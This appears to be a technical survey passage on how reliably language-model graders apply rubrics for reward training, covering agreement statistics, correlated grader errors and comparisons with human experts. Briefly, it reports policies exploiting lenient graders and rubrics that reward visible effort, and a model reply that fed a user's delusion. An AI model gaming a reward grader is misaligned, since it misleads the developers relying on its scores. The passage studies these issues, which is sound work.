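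The rare verdict matters especially for a reward grader because GRPO uses only differences within a group. A criterion that almost all responses meet therefore affects training only through the few responses that the grader marks as failing.

### When kappa equals Youden's J

Kappa measures agreement between two raters, whereas Youden's J is used when a grader is checked against the true labels. The two have the same value if one rater's labels are taken as the truth and both raters pass the same share of items.

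Call the share that both pass p. Since the grader passes as many items as the standard does, every wrongly passed item must have a wrongly failed one to match. Call the share of all items in each of these groups d. The false positive rate is then d ÷ (1 − p) and the false negative rate is d ÷ p, so:

J = 1 − d ÷ (1 − p) − d ÷ p = 1 − d ÷ [p(1 − p)]

The observed agreement is 1 − 2d, and the chance agreement is p² + (1 − p)², which equals 1 − 2p(1 − p). Therefore:

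κ = [2p(1 − p) − 2d] ÷ [2p(1 − p)] = 1 − d ÷ [p(1 − p)]

In the lopsided set, p is 0.9 and d is 0.05, which gives 0.44 for both. If grader B's verdicts were correct, grader A would have a false positive rate of 50% and a false negative rate of 5.6%. The result from Fan and colleagues implies that a criterion with weight 5 would then count in the expected reward like a perfectly graded criterion with a weight of about 2.2, so the low kappa reflects a real weakness in this case.

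If the pass rates differ, the general relation is κ = 2p(1 − p)J ÷ [p(1 − r) + r(1 − p)], where r is the share the grader passes. In the table of the unchanging grader, kappa fell below J because the grader passed fewer items than it should have. But kappa alone makes a lenient grader look better than J does, at least when most criteria are met. For example, if 90% of criteria are truly met and a grader passes all of those plus half of the unmet ones, its J is 0.50 but its kappa is 0.64.

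### The same grader on the same response

Measured this way, current graders are very stable. Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5 mini, the grader behind their results for *Rubricon*, a method for generating rubrics, on more than 3,400 pairs of a response and an expert-written criterion. They ran it at a temperature of 1.0, so its outputs could vary. Across eight runs, its verdicts agreed on 97.2% of criteria, with an average kappa of 0.943 between runs.

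In *SWE Atlas*, a benchmark for coding agents, Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.5 grade 30 answers about software projects five times. All five runs gave the same verdict on all but about four of 510 items (99.2%), and the average kappa was 0.983. Requiring all five runs to agree is stricter than the measure in *Rubricon*, where 97.2% appears to be the average agreement between two runs. The criteria were also unusually clean, because the team had removed any that at least two of three experts considered invalid, ambiguous or too prescriptive.

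Han and Kim ran each of their five graders three times on part of their data. The table shows how often two runs of the same grader gave different scores under the original rubrics.

| Grader | News summaries, scored 1 to 5 | HealthBench criteria, met or not met |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 8.6% | 3.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 6.2% | 2.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.2% | 0.0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 24.6% | 8.6% |
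| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 10.2% | 2.5% |

All five graders changed their verdicts less often on yes-or-no criteria, where small shifts in assessment don't alter the result. Haiku's near-perfect consistency is due in large part to its temperature setting of 0, which removes most of the randomness. But on a criterion that forbids questions, Haiku passed a response consisting only of questions, so its verdicts can be repeatable and still be wrong.

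*Rubricon* also found that a grader can be highly stable but have mediocre accuracy. GPT-5 mini had a kappa of 0.943 with its own earlier verdicts but 0.581 with the experts. Most of its disagreements with the experts would recur in every run, so rerunning it would not expose them.

Rerunning the grader on identical text is also an easy test. A policy in training keeps producing new phrasings of the same content, so it matters whether the verdict stays the same when a response is reworded. Vishnubhotla and colleagues translated every response into five languages and also had GPT-4o mini rewrite each of the 300 advice responses in ten ways, for example more formally, more cautiously or with the conclusion first. They compared each grader's verdicts across versions of the same response.

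For the criterion on explaining the decision, the six graders' alphas ranged from 0.63 to 0.97 across languages but only from 0.24 to 0.47 across rewordings. Part of this drop may be legitimate, because some of the rewordings were compressed and may have lost the explanation. A cleaner test would have people confirm that the correct verdict is the same for each version.

GPT-4o mini had 100% agreement across languages on whether the advice was safe, because it gave the same verdict on every response in every language. Alpha can't be calculated in that case because the expected disagreement is zero. A grader that passes everything will look perfectly stable when measured by percent agreement.

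### Different graders on the same response

Replacing the grader usually changes more verdicts than rerunning it. Raghavendra and colleagues compared three strong models on 1,306 verdicts in *SWE Atlas*. Kappa was 0.837 between Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, 0.746 between Gemini and Claude Opus 4.6, and 0.739 between Opus and GPT-5.4. They attribute the relatively high agreement to criteria that each test one thing and can be judged without outside context.

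Agreement varies widely in other studies. In *RECOM* (2026), three small open models scored 10,000 answers to questions from Reddit, with an alpha of 0.898 for relevance and 0.853 for faithfulness. In *MÖVE* (2026), a German public-sector benchmark, three graders each scored 200 samples per measure, and alpha was only 0.42 for sensitivity to irrelevant material. The graders' rankings of the samples agreed about as poorly as their scores did, so differences in strictness don't fully explain the disagreement. The five graders in Han and Kim's study, several of them much newer, had an alpha of 0.375 on HealthBench's criteria.

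These figures can't be used to rank the graders, since each also depends on the criterion and on how much the responses differ. Graders agree easily when some answers are excellent and others are useless. During training, the grader compares responses that one policy wrote to the same prompt, and these are often similar. Agreement measured on a benchmark that mixes responses from strong and weak models may therefore overstate agreement on the responses compared in training.

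Some disagreement between graders is harmless because they differ only in strictness. Tkachenko and colleagues had three models score the same saved responses from two policies, one trained with their rubrics and the other with rubrics from a competing method.

| Grader | Competing rubrics | *Rubricon* rubrics | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 0.708 | 0.739 | 0.032 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.648 | 0.675 | 0.027 |
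| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.536 | 0.571 | 0.035 |

Claude Sonnet 5 gave scores about 17 points lower than Gemini did, but all three graders scored the same policy higher by a similar margin. GRPO training would cancel such a shift only if it were the same for every response in a group.

### Does more agreement bring graders closer to people?

In *Agreement Without Alignment* (October 2026), Han and Kim had a model rewrite the clauses that graders disputed, and tested whether more agreement also brings graders closer to human judgment. They fixed their hypotheses, measures and tests under version control before the evaluation, and used three datasets that people had already scored.

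- SummEval has news summaries, and three experts had rated each on four qualities. The study used 400 of them.
- The HealthBench set has 1,000 medical responses, each with the majority verdict of physicians on one criterion.
- USR has 360 chat responses that three people had rated on six qualities.

The researchers used a fifth of each dataset to find unclear clauses and kept the rest for evaluation. They split the data by article or conversation so that no source text appeared in both parts. The editor model broke the rubrics into clauses, except on HealthBench, where the researchers used the 34 existing criteria as clauses.

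The five graders form ten pairs, and a clause's disagreement rate was the share of those pairs that gave different verdicts on the trial items. For each quality, the procedure selected the clauses with the highest rates, up to five but no more than half of that quality's clauses. The editor rewrote each selected clause once, without ever seeing a human score.

The same editor rewrote 23 clauses in each condition. In the control condition, these were drawn at random from the clauses the procedure had not selected. This control separates the effect of choosing disputed clauses from the effect of editing any clauses at all.

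The table shows the planned comparisons, with 95% confidence intervals. It reports agreement with people as Kendall's tau for SummEval, macro F1 for HealthBench and Spearman's rank correlation for USR.

| Dataset | Alpha, compared with the original rubric | Alpha, compared with the control | Agreement with people, compared with the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval | +0.069 (0.046 to 0.092) | +0.074 (0.047 to 0.097) | −0.007 (−0.037 to 0.021) |
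| HealthBench | −0.012 (−0.031 to 0.007) | +0.003 (−0.017 to 0.023) | −0.023 (−0.043 to −0.003) |
| USR | +0.027 (0.007 to 0.047) | +0.007 (−0.009 to 0.023) | +0.005 (−0.011 to 0.023) |

Han and Kim decided in advance to count a change in alpha only if it was at least 0.05 and its interval excluded zero. On SummEval, the change met these criteria in both comparisons. The gain over the control was as large as the gain over the original, so the improvement came from choosing the disputed clauses. The experts' ratings were no easier to predict than before.

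No result on the other two datasets met the criteria. The rise on USR was less than 0.05. On HealthBench, agreement with physicians dropped by 0.023, but the drop was not significant after correction for nine tests (p = 0.155). The rewritten HealthBench criteria covered only 120 of the 799 evaluation items, which would have diluted any effect.

The control rubrics produced slightly better agreement with people than the targeted ones on all three datasets, by 0.022, 0.007 and 0.012. Every interval included zero, so the differences may be due to chance. Even so, they are a reason for caution about using agreement between graders as the goal of rubric editing. Targeted rewriting also didn't make every grader more consistent with itself. On the summaries, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite became more consistent, but Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 became less consistent.

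The study shows that alpha can rise clearly without a detectable rise in accuracy, but not that this always happens. The editor and three of the five graders were Claude models, so the rewriting may have favored interpretations that Claude models share. The researchers did not test whether the two rubrics were equivalent, and the SummEval interval does not rule out a small gain in agreement with experts.

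### Dropping disputed criteria instead

*CalibratedRubric* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) got a more encouraging result from the same signal. It discards criteria on which graders disagree and leaves the others unchanged. On JudgmentBench, one of its four benchmarks, this raised kappa with human labels from 0.604 to 0.743.

Their starting point was a stricter method that kept a criterion only if all graders agreed on it for every system's response. Chen and colleagues show that this discards good criteria at an alarming rate. If K graders each make independent errors at rate ε, a criterion survives a test on M responses with probability:

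[(1 − ε)^K + ε^K]^M

With three graders and a 5% error rate, 29% of criteria pass a test on eight responses, and about 5% pass one on 20. The pass rate depends on the number of responses and has little to do with the quality of the criteria.

Chen and colleagues instead estimate how consistently graders can apply each criterion:

(1 + responses with unanimous verdicts) ÷ (2 + responses tested)

If the graders are unanimous on 18 of 20 responses, the estimate is 19 ÷ 22, or 0.86, and the criterion stays if this exceeds a chosen threshold. Adding 1 to the numerator and 2 to the denominator makes the estimate less extreme when there are few responses. The estimate uses raw agreement, so a criterion that nearly every response meets can score well without being useful. A second step removes criteria that give the same verdict on every response and favors those that best separate the systems.

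The two studies are compatible. Han and Kim kept every disputed clause and had to decide what it meant, so they could get it wrong. A filter removes disputed clauses, many of which human raters probably also find hard to judge. Average agreement with people can then rise because the remaining criteria are easier, even if no grader has improved on any single verdict. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that applying a criterion consistently is necessary but does not guarantee that experts would endorse it.

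Filtering has a drawback in training that a benchmark score doesn't measure. In the ibuprofen rubric, graders would disagree about whether a pharmacist satisfies the criterion about seeing a doctor, so that criterion might be the first removed. The policy would then get no reward for advice that may matter more than the rest of the rubric. The method also needs at least three graders. With only two, unanimity is the same as agreement between the pair, and Chen and colleagues say it provides no independent signal about the criterion.

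### Why a panel is worth fewer votes than it has members

There is evidence that models often make the same mistakes on the same items. The calculation of surviving criteria instead assumed that graders make independent errors, which would make a unanimous panel almost certainly right.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured the effect with a formula from survey sampling:

effective votes = k ÷ [1 + (k − 1)φ]

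Here k is the number of graders and φ is the average correlation between their errors. Kohli calculated φ by marking each verdict as right or wrong and correlating these marks for every pair of graders. The panel is worth k votes if the errors are unrelated (φ = 0) and one vote if they always occur together (φ = 1).

Kohli tested nine graders from seven model families on whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. On the main set of 1,000 items, the correlation φ was 0.391, so the nine graders were equivalent to 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent votes. At that correlation, adding more graders could not raise the total above 1 ÷ 0.391, or about 2.6 votes.

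The majority verdict of the nine graders was right on 72.0% of items, and the best single grader was right on 71.8%. If the graders had the same individual error rates but erred independently, the majority would have been right on about 94%. The graders were unanimous on 319 items and wrong on 29 of these, so their unanimous verdicts were right 90.9% of the time. If their errors had been independent, that figure would have been about 99.99%.

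Part of this correlation may come from the standard used to identify errors. Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree, and some of the "errors" on those items are probably defensible minority readings. Items that everyone finds difficult also produce shared errors, although Kohli attributes only 6.8% of the shortfall to difficulty. The judgments measured here were not rubric verdicts, but a test in which the graders chose the better of two responses gave nearly the same result, with 2.0 effective votes.

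Other panels show the same pattern with somewhat different numbers. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of labels for online shopping products, 21 combinations of model and prompt were equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes. The average error correlation was 0.53 between graders from the same model family and 0.34 between graders from different families, so adding a new family helped more than adding a new prompt. That panel outperformed each of its members, whereas Kohli's panel failed to do so on two of three datasets.

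*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten open-weight graders together provided as much evidence as 3.51 independent votes. The graders made some of the same errors, and differences in model family, prompt style or training seed did not remove them.

Running a single grader repeatedly adds even less. If about half the criteria in the *Rubricon* test were met, the reported kappas imply that GPT-5 mini disagreed with the experts on about 21% of them and that its errors in two runs had a correlation of about 0.92. Eight runs would then be equivalent to roughly 1.1 independent votes. A majority vote over repeated runs can remove random errors, but it can't correct a criterion the grader consistently misreads.

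Shared errors also make agreement between graders hard to interpret. Suppose two graders each have a J of 0.8 and pass the correct share of criteria. If their errors are independent, their kappa with each other should be only 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. If it is 0.85, they may be better graders than the developer thought, or they may be making the same mistakes. The developer can tell which only by comparing the graders with an outside standard.

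The same caution applies to the reference panels researchers use to check a training grader. At the correlation Kohli found, a panel of three, like the one Mahmoud and colleagues used, is worth about 1.7 independent votes. Developers can also overstate the certainty of an experiment's result by counting every vote separately. If ten graders each compare 100 pairs of responses, they produce 1,000 votes, but *Agreement Overstates Evidence* shows that treating these as independent observations can change the conclusion of a statistical test. It proposes combining the ten votes on each pair first, then running the test on the 100 combined results.

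## Agreement between model graders and human experts

For most rubrics, human judgments are the only outside standard for evaluating a model grader. But human judges also disagree with one another, so a grader's agreement score depends on who judged the responses and how the researchers resolved those disagreements.

### How often physicians agree

Many studies of medical graders use HealthBench's method of comparing a model's verdicts with those of physicians. *ClinConsensus* (2026) explains that HealthBench treats each verdict as a yes-or-no classification and reports macro F1. *LiveMedBench* (2026) notes that this score is the same for two physicians whichever one is treated as correct, so agreement among physicians and agreement between physicians and a grader can be measured on the same scale.

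*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyzed 29,511 cases from this comparison. Each case pairs a response with one of 34 criteria, and usually two of the 186 physicians judged it. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases. The disagreement rate ranged from 19.2% for criteria about hedging to 30.0% for criteria about seeking context, and was 25.8% for emergency referrals. Since 77% of the verdicts were "met", chance alone would produce agreement on about 65% of cases, so the physicians' kappa was only about 0.36.

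Model graders agreed with physicians slightly less than physicians agreed with each other in a small comparison from *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation of HealthBench. On 52 of the original English cases, the graders scored between 0.667 and 0.674 against the physicians' verdicts, while the physicians scored 0.728 against each other.

The Japanese project also shows how the choice of standard changes the comparison. Its two physicians agreed with each other on 75.6% of 911 items (kappa 0.512, macro F1 0.756), but they scored 0.858 and 0.898 against the final labels, which settle their disputes. These scores fall short of 1 by 0.142 and 0.102, which add up to 0.244, the same as the shortfall in their mutual score. This would happen if the final labels sided with one physician or the other in every dispute and kept every verdict they shared, in which case any mistake both physicians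 made would remain in the labels.

*JHealthBench-L* uses the two physicians' score against each other, 0.756, as the benchmark for graders. A grader that scored 0.80 against the final labels would exceed this benchmark but still match those labels less accurately than either physician did.

*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) makes a fairer comparison. Three senior physicians who had not worked on the rubrics judged 159 responses without seeing each other's verdicts or the grader's. The researchers scored each physician against the shared verdict of the other two, and a fourth physician decided when those two disagreed. The alternative annotator test formalizes a similar idea.

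The study accepts the grader if its macro F1 is at least the lower quartile of the physicians' scores, or if the 95% confidence interval for its macro F1 includes the physicians' average. Under the second condition, a smaller test makes a mediocre grader easier to accept because it widens the interval.

### RuVerBench: 2,458 verdicts on long material

*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* introduced RuVerBench, which has 1,615 verdicts on research reports and 843 on coding trajectories. A trajectory is the full record of an agent's work, including messages, tool calls and tool results. The reports average about 7,100 tokens and the trajectories about 49,400. The rubric criteria come from existing benchmarks, including ResearchRubrics.

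The researchers tested nine professional annotation teams and hired the most accurate one for each type of material. The hired annotators and an internal group then labelled every item independently. The two groups agreed on 90.4% of items, with a kappa of 0.808. The researchers rechecked the evidence for every disagreement. The labelling took about 500 hours, or 12 minutes per item. At that pace, checking the 10,000 criterion scores from one training step in the study by Bhattarai and colleagues would take about 2,000 hours.

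The table shows balanced accuracy against the final labels for the two human groups and six of the 18 models. Random verdicts would score 50.

| | Research reports | Coding trajectories |
|---|---|---|
| Hired annotators | 95.4 | 94.8 |
| Internal annotators | 93.6 | 86.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.7 | 86.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 92.2 | 84.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.7 | 85.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.4 | 89.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 89.3 | 70.8 |
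| Llama-3.1-8B | 51.6 | 61.7 |

The average human scores are 94.5 for reports and 90.5 for trajectories, so the best model graders match people on reports and score about one point lower on trajectories. But the human average for trajectories combines two groups that scored very differently. GPT-5.4 beat the internal group by three points and trailed the hired annotators by more than five. The comparison also somewhat favors people, because their own verdicts were used to produce the final labels.

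Smaller models lose much more accuracy on the longer material. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B was close to GPT-5.4 on reports but scored 70.8 on trajectories. That score corresponds to a Youden's J of about 0.42, so a criterion graded at that level would carry less than half its weight in the expected reward.

GPT-5.4 has the best balanced accuracy on trajectories, 89.4, but more than a third of its "not met" verdicts could still be wrong, because 698 of the 843 criteria are truly met. If it misjudged 10.6% of both met and unmet criteria, which would give that score, it would correctly fail about 130 criteria and wrongly fail about 74.

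Accuracy also varies with the type of criterion. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 87.8 on criteria about an agent's planning but 72.1 on criteria about its tool use. When grading reports, GPT-5.4 scored 95.1 on format criteria and 86.4 on logic criteria.

The researchers read through the errors and found two main kinds. Graders accepted partial evidence as if it satisfied the whole criterion, or they added requirements that the criterion didn't contain. In one example of the first kind, a user asked a coding agent to paste a secret key. The agent's hidden instructions forbade revealing secrets or mentioning the rule against it. The agent refused but cited the rule. The grader passed the response because the agent had kept the key secret, though the criterion was that the agent must not quote or paraphrase its hidden instructions.

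The same model can be strict on one kind of material and lenient on another. GPT-5.4 often treated optional conditions as requirements when grading trajectories, but accepted near-matches in reports. Claude Opus 4.7 sometimes overlooked missing steps in trajectories, but was strict about facts and formatting in reports.

Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 seem to make mostly different mistakes, but to share more of them than chance would produce. The average overlap between their sets of errors was 16.1% on reports and 20.6% on trajectories, which the researchers call surprisingly low. If overlap means the shared errors as a percentage of all items that either grader got wrong, unrelated errors would produce only about 4% and 7% for graders this accurate. The reported figures would then imply an error correlation of a little over 0.2, making the three graders equivalent to about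 two independent votes by the formula Kohli used.

### Strict prompts, batches and repeated votes

RuVerBench also tested ways of running a grader, using six models and a fifth of the data. A "strict" prompt told the grader to pass a criterion only if the response satisfied it explicitly and completely. A "flexible" prompt told it to accept equivalent wording. The table lists the graders from most to least accurate and shows how many points each prompt changed their balanced accuracy on coding trajectories.

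| Grader | Strict prompt | Flexible prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | −9.2 | −2.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | −1.0 | −8.1 |
| GLM-5.1 | −4.6 | −4.1 |
| Seed 2.0 Pro | +2.8 | +1.8 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | +8.5 | −5.6 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | +11.8 | −5.2 |

The results only partly support the researchers' conclusion that weaker models are more sensitive to the prompt. The two weakest models gained the most from strictness, but Kimi K2.6, the strongest of the six, lost more than nine points. The test is also small. If the subset has the same mix as the full benchmark, it contains only about 29 unmet coding criteria, so changing the verdict on one of them moves balanced accuracy by about 1.7 points. On research reports, no prompt changed a score by more than four points.

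Putting several criteria into one call saves money because the grader reads the material only once. This changed accuracy little on reports, but on trajectories every model lost accuracy once a call contained four or five criteria, often by ten points or more. Huynh and colleagues also found a large drop with combined calls on InfoBench, so the effect is not limited to very long material.

Taking the majority of several verdicts from the same grader improved agreement with human experts on both kinds of material, with a larger gain on trajectories. Most of the gain came from the first three to five votes.

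### Clean criteria and disputed ones

Before collecting any labels, the RuVerBench researchers removed about 6% of the source criteria as ambiguous or impossible to verify. One of these asked for the "most up-to-date" information without fixing a date. They also excluded criteria that called for a subjective preference or combined several independent conditions. The original ibuprofen criterion, which had two requirements, might have been removed for this reason. RuVerBench's scores therefore measure how graders perform on clean, human-written criteria, and accuracy could well be lower on rubrics that a model writes in one pass.

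For *RUBRICEVAL*, Pan, Lin and colleagues (2026) selected their material in nearly the opposite way. Four models graded responses against full checklists of instructions, and the researchers discarded every criterion on which all four agreed. The models then judged the remaining criteria one at a time. The 2,034 items on which they now agreed became the easy set. Where they still disagreed, two more models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, read their reasons and each gave a verdict. The 1,452 items on which those two agreed became the hard set, and the researchers dropped the rest.

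GPT-4o had a balanced accuracy of 84.4% on the easy set and 56.0% on the hard set, barely better than guessing. On the hard set, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 55.7%, Gemini 3 Pro 83.0% and o3 84.8%. These figures aren't estimates of everyday accuracy, since the selection removed the criteria that are easiest to grade.

Models also supplied nearly all the labels. In a check of 160 items from both sets, people agreed with 85.0% of the labels (kappa 0.702). In an earlier test on disputed cases, verdicts from the two-model procedure matched human labels 85.4% of the time. A flawless grader might therefore score only about 85% on the hard set, roughly the same as o3. The top of the ranking is also hard to interpret because o3 helped set the answers. Helping to set them didn't guarantee a high score, though, since a version of DeepSeek-R1 reached only 73.6%.

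### Lenient graders and strict ones

In *BLUEX v2*, Santos, Bonás and colleagues (2026) used the Brazilian model Sabiá-4 to grade answers to university entrance exams. Two people checked 200 verdicts. They agreed with each other on 94.5% (kappa 0.820), while Sabiá-4 agreed with one of them on 89.5% (0.690) and with the other on 87.0% (0.640). Most of the model's errors were false positives. The true gap between human-human and model-human agreement may be larger, because the researchers refined the grading prompt by studying Sabiá-4's disagreements with human annotators, possibly including some from the test verdicts.

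Santos and colleagues prefer slight leniency to strictness in a benchmark that ranks models. Leniency is a riskier bias when the grader supplies a reward, because the policy can learn to produce whatever earns undeserved credit.

*Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (Goel, Hazra and colleagues, 2025) found the opposite bias. Three machine learning experts per research goal judged research plans against rubrics, and three frontier models graded the same plans. The table shows how often each model agreed with the experts' majority verdict.

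| Grader | Trained policy: experts passed | Trained policy: experts failed | Initial policy: experts passed | Initial policy: experts failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 34.1% | 96.2% | 31.2% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 45.5% | 89.2% | 49.4% | 90.7% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 29.3% | 95.0% | 22.1% | 97.7% |

The models rejected at least half of the items the experts had passed, but rarely passed items the experts had rejected. If the experts were right, GPT-5 Thinking's J on the trained policy's plans was only 0.24.

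The experts may have used a different standard from the model graders. Goel and colleagues report that the experts tended to pass an item if the plan addressed it at all, even imperfectly. The graders' instructions allowed a pass only if the relevant part of the plan violated none of seven general guidelines, on matters such as cost and justification. Either standard could be reasonable, and a codebook pilot would have exposed the difference before anyone calculated agreement.

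In the same project, the researchers found that models small enough to run on their own hardware were often too lenient as graders, so they made the training grader list a plan's weaknesses before judging each item. This made it stricter and brought its grades closer to Claude 4 Sonnet's. But the table suggests that Claude 4 Sonnet was itself far stricter than the experts, so closer agreement with a stronger model doesn't necessarily mean closer agreement with people.

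### Evidence from text annotation

Researchers who use models to code interviews and political texts have run larger comparisons between models and people. *Can Large Language Models Reliably Code Qualitative Humanitarian Data?* (Marston, Kreutzer and colleagues, 2026) tested 46 model configurations on 150 invented statements in which refugees describe their needs. The task was to choose the main need in each statement from nine categories. Two experienced coders agreed very closely (alpha 0.938), and a lead researcher settled their disagreements. Thirty-two configurations reached an alpha of at least 0.80 against the resulting labels, and the best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, reached 0.922.

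Alpha was much higher when models reasoned before answering, rising from 0.606 to 0.815 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and from 0.664 to 0.899 for one of the Gemma 4 models. This matters for reward graders because developers may be tempted to turn reasoning off to save money.

Most errors by the better models were fairly mild. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose another important need in 6.6% of its answers and an irrelevant category in 0.9%. However, the conditions were favorable, because the people and the models worked from the same detailed codebook and Claude Opus 4.6 had generated the statements, which may be tidier than real interviews. Marston and colleagues also warn that a model can give the right label for a poor reason, such as matching a keyword, and then fail on other material.

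In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) argue that recent models and attentive people can't be told apart by how often they agree. They took one coding task from each of 14 political science studies and gave 100 texts per task to 13 models and three human coders.

In the seven tasks on which human coders agreed most, alpha between them averaged 0.61, and every model except Mistral 7B had an alpha between 0.47 and 0.64 with the coders. In the other seven tasks, alpha between coders averaged 0.28, and the same models had alphas between 0.29 and 0.44 with them.

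The human standard in this study was low. Its three authors, all doctoral students, did the coding without training, piloting or discussing difficult cases, so that people and models would have exactly the same information. In 11 of the 14 tasks, their alpha was below 0.67, the minimum Marston and colleagues set for even tentatively reliable coding. The coders acknowledge that a trained team would probably agree more. The study therefore shows that models can match untrained coders, which is a weaker claim than matching experts.

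Its findings about disagreement are more useful for rubric design. In the more reliable tasks, the models agreed with a human coder on about 89% of the texts where the other two coders agreed with each other, but on only 66% of the texts where they didn't. The models also disagreed with one another most on the texts the human coders disagreed about, so some apparent grader errors probably come from unclear texts or rules.

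Nakamura and colleagues then rewrote the codebook for one task with clearer definitions and rules for mixed cases. Agreement between the human coders rose from 0.27 to 0.64, and agreement between several models and the coders reached between 0.54 and 0.64. The coders had written the new rules and had seen the texts before, which must have helped them. The models had no memory of the first round, so their improvement is better evidence that the new wording helped. Two small models got worse with the longer instructions.

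In Han and Kim's study, clearer clauses made graders agree more with each other but did not increase their agreement with people. One likely reason for the difference is that Nakamura and colleagues, who supplied the human verdicts, also decided what the ambiguous rules meant.

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition*, try to separate errors caused by an ambiguous task from those that belong to the model. They ask two new annotators to code a sample and compare their error rate, h, with the model's error rate, m. They estimate the part of the model's errors that the task accounts for as:

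task-driven errors = m × h ÷ (h + m)

If people are wrong on 10% of items and the model on 15%, the formula attributes 6 percentage points of the model's error rate to the task and 9 to the model. It uses only the totals, so the result is the same whether people and the model fail on the same items or different ones. The item-by-item comparison by Nakamura and colleagues is better evidence that their errors share a cause.

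### When an average hides a failing criterion

Reese, Haimes and colleagues (2026), in *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations*, tested model graders on replies to users with symptoms of psychosis. Clinicians helped write seven criteria, and two people without clinical training applied them to 64 replies. The raters had a kappa of 0.80 and settled their disagreements together.

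Overall kappa with the agreed verdicts was 0.75 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.74 for the majority vote of three graders. For individual criteria, the majority's kappa ranged from 0.97, for whether a reply fails to suggest professional help, to 0.34, for whether it encourages or embellishes a delusion. For example, one user believed that hostile forces were attacking them, and Llama told the user to create a protective barrier. A developer who saw only the overall figure could use the grader to discourage replies like this without knowing that it was bad at detecting them. The 0.34 is imprecise because it rests on only 64 replies.

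Pooling criteria can make a useless grader appear to agree with experts. For example, a grader that never reads the response would match most expert judgments if it always passed criterion A, which most responses meet, and always failed criterion B, which few meet.

| | Criterion A | Criterion B | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly met | 90 of 100 | 10 of 100 | 100 of 200 |
| Grader marks as met | 100 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 100 of 200 |
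| Agreement | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Kappa | 0 | 0 | 0.80 |

The pooled kappa of 0.80 equals the kappa between the two human raters in the psychosis study, but the grader reaches it entirely by giving each criterion its more common verdict. Pooling also inflates balanced accuracy, which is 50% on each criterion but 90% on the pooled verdicts.

### Why a fixed test set cannot settle the matter

In GRPO, a grader that never reads the response would give every response in a group the same score, so the policy would learn nothing. Most agreement tests would not expose this, because they pool verdicts from many prompts. RuVerBench, for example, pairs each prompt with a single output, so it can measure how often a grader is right across prompts, but not whether it can distinguish similar responses to the same prompt.

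The responses also change as the policy learns. In *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics with a rubric score for each whole response. In 48.1% of its responses to problems from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, the model repeatedly rewrote and rechecked its steps, often without finishing. Xie and colleagues attribute this to rubrics that reward visible effort, so the cause may be the criteria rather than the grader's verdicts. Either way, a test set collected before training would probably contain few such responses, so a high score on it would be weak evidence of how well the grader handles them.

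When Goel and colleagues trained a policy to write research plans, the training grader's scores kept rising, but after about 120 steps the scores from Claude 4 Sonnet no longer kept pace. The training grader was a frozen copy of the initial model, so it stayed the same while the plans it graded changed.

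## Whether a correctly applied rubric measures quality

Agreement with experts on individual verdicts shows that a grader applies the criteria the way people do, but not that a response meeting those criteria is good. Showing that requires evidence of validity, the degree to which the score reflects the quality developers want to measure.

Suppose a rubric for the feverish baby gives one point for each of ten facts about fever in infants. One response lists all ten and mentions near the end that a doctor should see the baby today. Another opens with that advice and adds two of the facts. The second response is better for the parent, but every competent grader will correctly give the first 10 points and the second 2 every time, in perfect agreement with the other graders.

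### Three ways to check validity

The first check is whether the rubric covers the concept it is meant to measure, which test designers call content validity. Before anyone grades a response, a doctor could read the fever rubric and notice that it gives no credit for putting urgent advice first.

A second check compares the scores with independent judgments of quality. Since experts may disagree about quality, some researchers instead construct responses whose order of quality they already know. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior* (2026) gives one model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, five sets of instructions, each designed to produce a different level of performance, and checks whether the rubric ranks the responses in the intended order.

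The third check, predictive validity, is whether high scores predict outcomes that matter, such as a sick baby reaching a doctor in time. Papers sometimes use the term more loosely. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026), for example, counts improvement on other benchmarks. Such gains show that training carries over to other tests, but those tests may miss the same aspects of quality.

Some of the best human evidence on whether a correctly applied rubric measures quality comes from *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026). Claude Opus 4.6 wrote answers to 30 legal tasks at three intended levels of quality. Practicing attorneys scored some answers against expert-written rubrics and compared others in pairs. The pairwise choices closely matched the intended order, with an average rank correlation of 0.908, while the rubric scores barely matched it (0.150). Scoring with rubrics also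 took more than twice as long. The rubrics already subtracted points for invented or irrelevant material, so including some penalties does not guarantee that a rubric measures quality.

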